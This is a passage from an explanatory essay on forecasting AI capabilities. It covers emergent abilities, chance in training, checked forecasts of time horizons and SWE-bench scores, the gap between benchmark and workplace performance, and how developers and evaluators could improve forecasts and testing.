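Later work weakens the arithmetic example. Exact-match scoring can show a sudden jump in arithmetic even when accuracy on each digit improves smoothly, and developers can now forecast many benchmark scores fairly well. But Ganguli and colleagues had a second reason for expecting surprises, which better forecasts of these scores don't address. People can ask a language model to do almost anything, so it may have an ability that nobody has thought to test, and developers can only forecast scores on tests that someone has already written.

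Chance in training also makes capabilities harder to forecast. Zhao and colleagues argue that to extrapolate a task score, we need to predict both the probability that a run learns the skill and the performance of a run that has learned it. For a dangerous skill, we also have to consider how many developers are training models. If each of five new models has an independent 20% chance of learning the skill, any one of them will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The true figure would probably be lower, because developers use similar data and methods, so their models tend to succeed or fail together.

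### Forecasts that people have checked

A trend can be useful for forecasting even if some models fall above or below it, as long as its predictions are closer to what happens than those of the alternatives. The only way to find out is to compare forecasts with results.

Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks, although those scores already existed when they made the prediction. They also found that programming ability explained more of the agent performance than any other ability did.

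*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models, using the results of earlier models to predict those of later ones. The chosen method predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then uses that rating to predict its task score. The paper forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The highest score that a major developer had reported by then was about 81%, for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast was about six points too high after nearly a year, which is good for a method that needs no information about how the new model will be built.

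Individual forecasters have guessed both too high and too low. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) revisits arguments for very fast progress that Greenblatt had found reasonably compelling, and which suggested that the best time horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without the expected leap. By contrast, Zvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

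In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) checked a more precise forecast. In January 2026 she had predicted a best time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

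That result alone was weak evidence against her forecast. Steady growth from about 5 hours to 24 would have put the best model at nearly 7 hours when Opus 4.6 appeared, within the measured interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The next record was stronger evidence. In May, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the horizon had apparently passed the bottom of her range with more than seven months left. We still can't score her median properly from that chart, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

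These cases are too few to estimate a reliable error rate for trend forecasting, and people are more likely to write about forecasts that turned out interesting. The cases still suggest that anyone extending a trend should allow for it speeding up or slowing down.

### From test scores to real work

A forecast can predict a benchmark correctly and still mislead people about how well AI performs in actual work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, horizon estimates based on the Epoch index are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the factor stayed at 33, performance at work would lag the forecast by five doublings, or about 22 months at the 131-day doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the delay would be longer.

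OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But the rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a forecast based only on the average would have been badly wrong about both.

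However, OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate in real use understates progress. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping the tasks the same, but it may leave out the kinds of work that are hardest to score.

METR tried to close some of this gap in November by updating its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker where the work requires judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Extending the trend for software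 tasks would not predict when that will change.

### What developers can do

Developers could learn more about how much scores are likely to vary between runs by repeating small runs. If a small run uses 1% of the planned model's compute, ten of them use 10%. Repeating runs at two or three sizes would show whether a skill's average score is rising because every run improves or because more runs succeed. The variation may be different at full scale, but a developer who has trained only one model of each size can't estimate it.

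Forecasters could publish an interval with each forecast before training ends. The interval should be for a new model's result, including variation between runs and in testing, because the narrower interval for the trend will exclude many ordinary results. METR's published intervals account for the choice of tasks and differences between attempts, but not for how much a second model trained with the same recipe would differ. After a few dozen forecasts, anyone could check whether about 80% of the results had fallen inside the 80% intervals.

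Neither step removes the need to test the finished model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten business days to judge how much the model might accelerate AI research. METR called the evaluation preliminary. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks for a full time-horizon evaluation, and it has not published horizons for some major models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

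A few failed attempts are also poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. If it fails a task six times out of six, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is still 39%. To bring the limit down to 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to the prompts and tools they had tried. The difference between these limits is important for a dangerous task that someone can attempt many times.

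Long tasks take time to prepare, so testers have to start before the model arrives. Even a rough trend is useful for this. Cotra's median forecast in January was already above the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure, which was a good reason to start building harder tasks.
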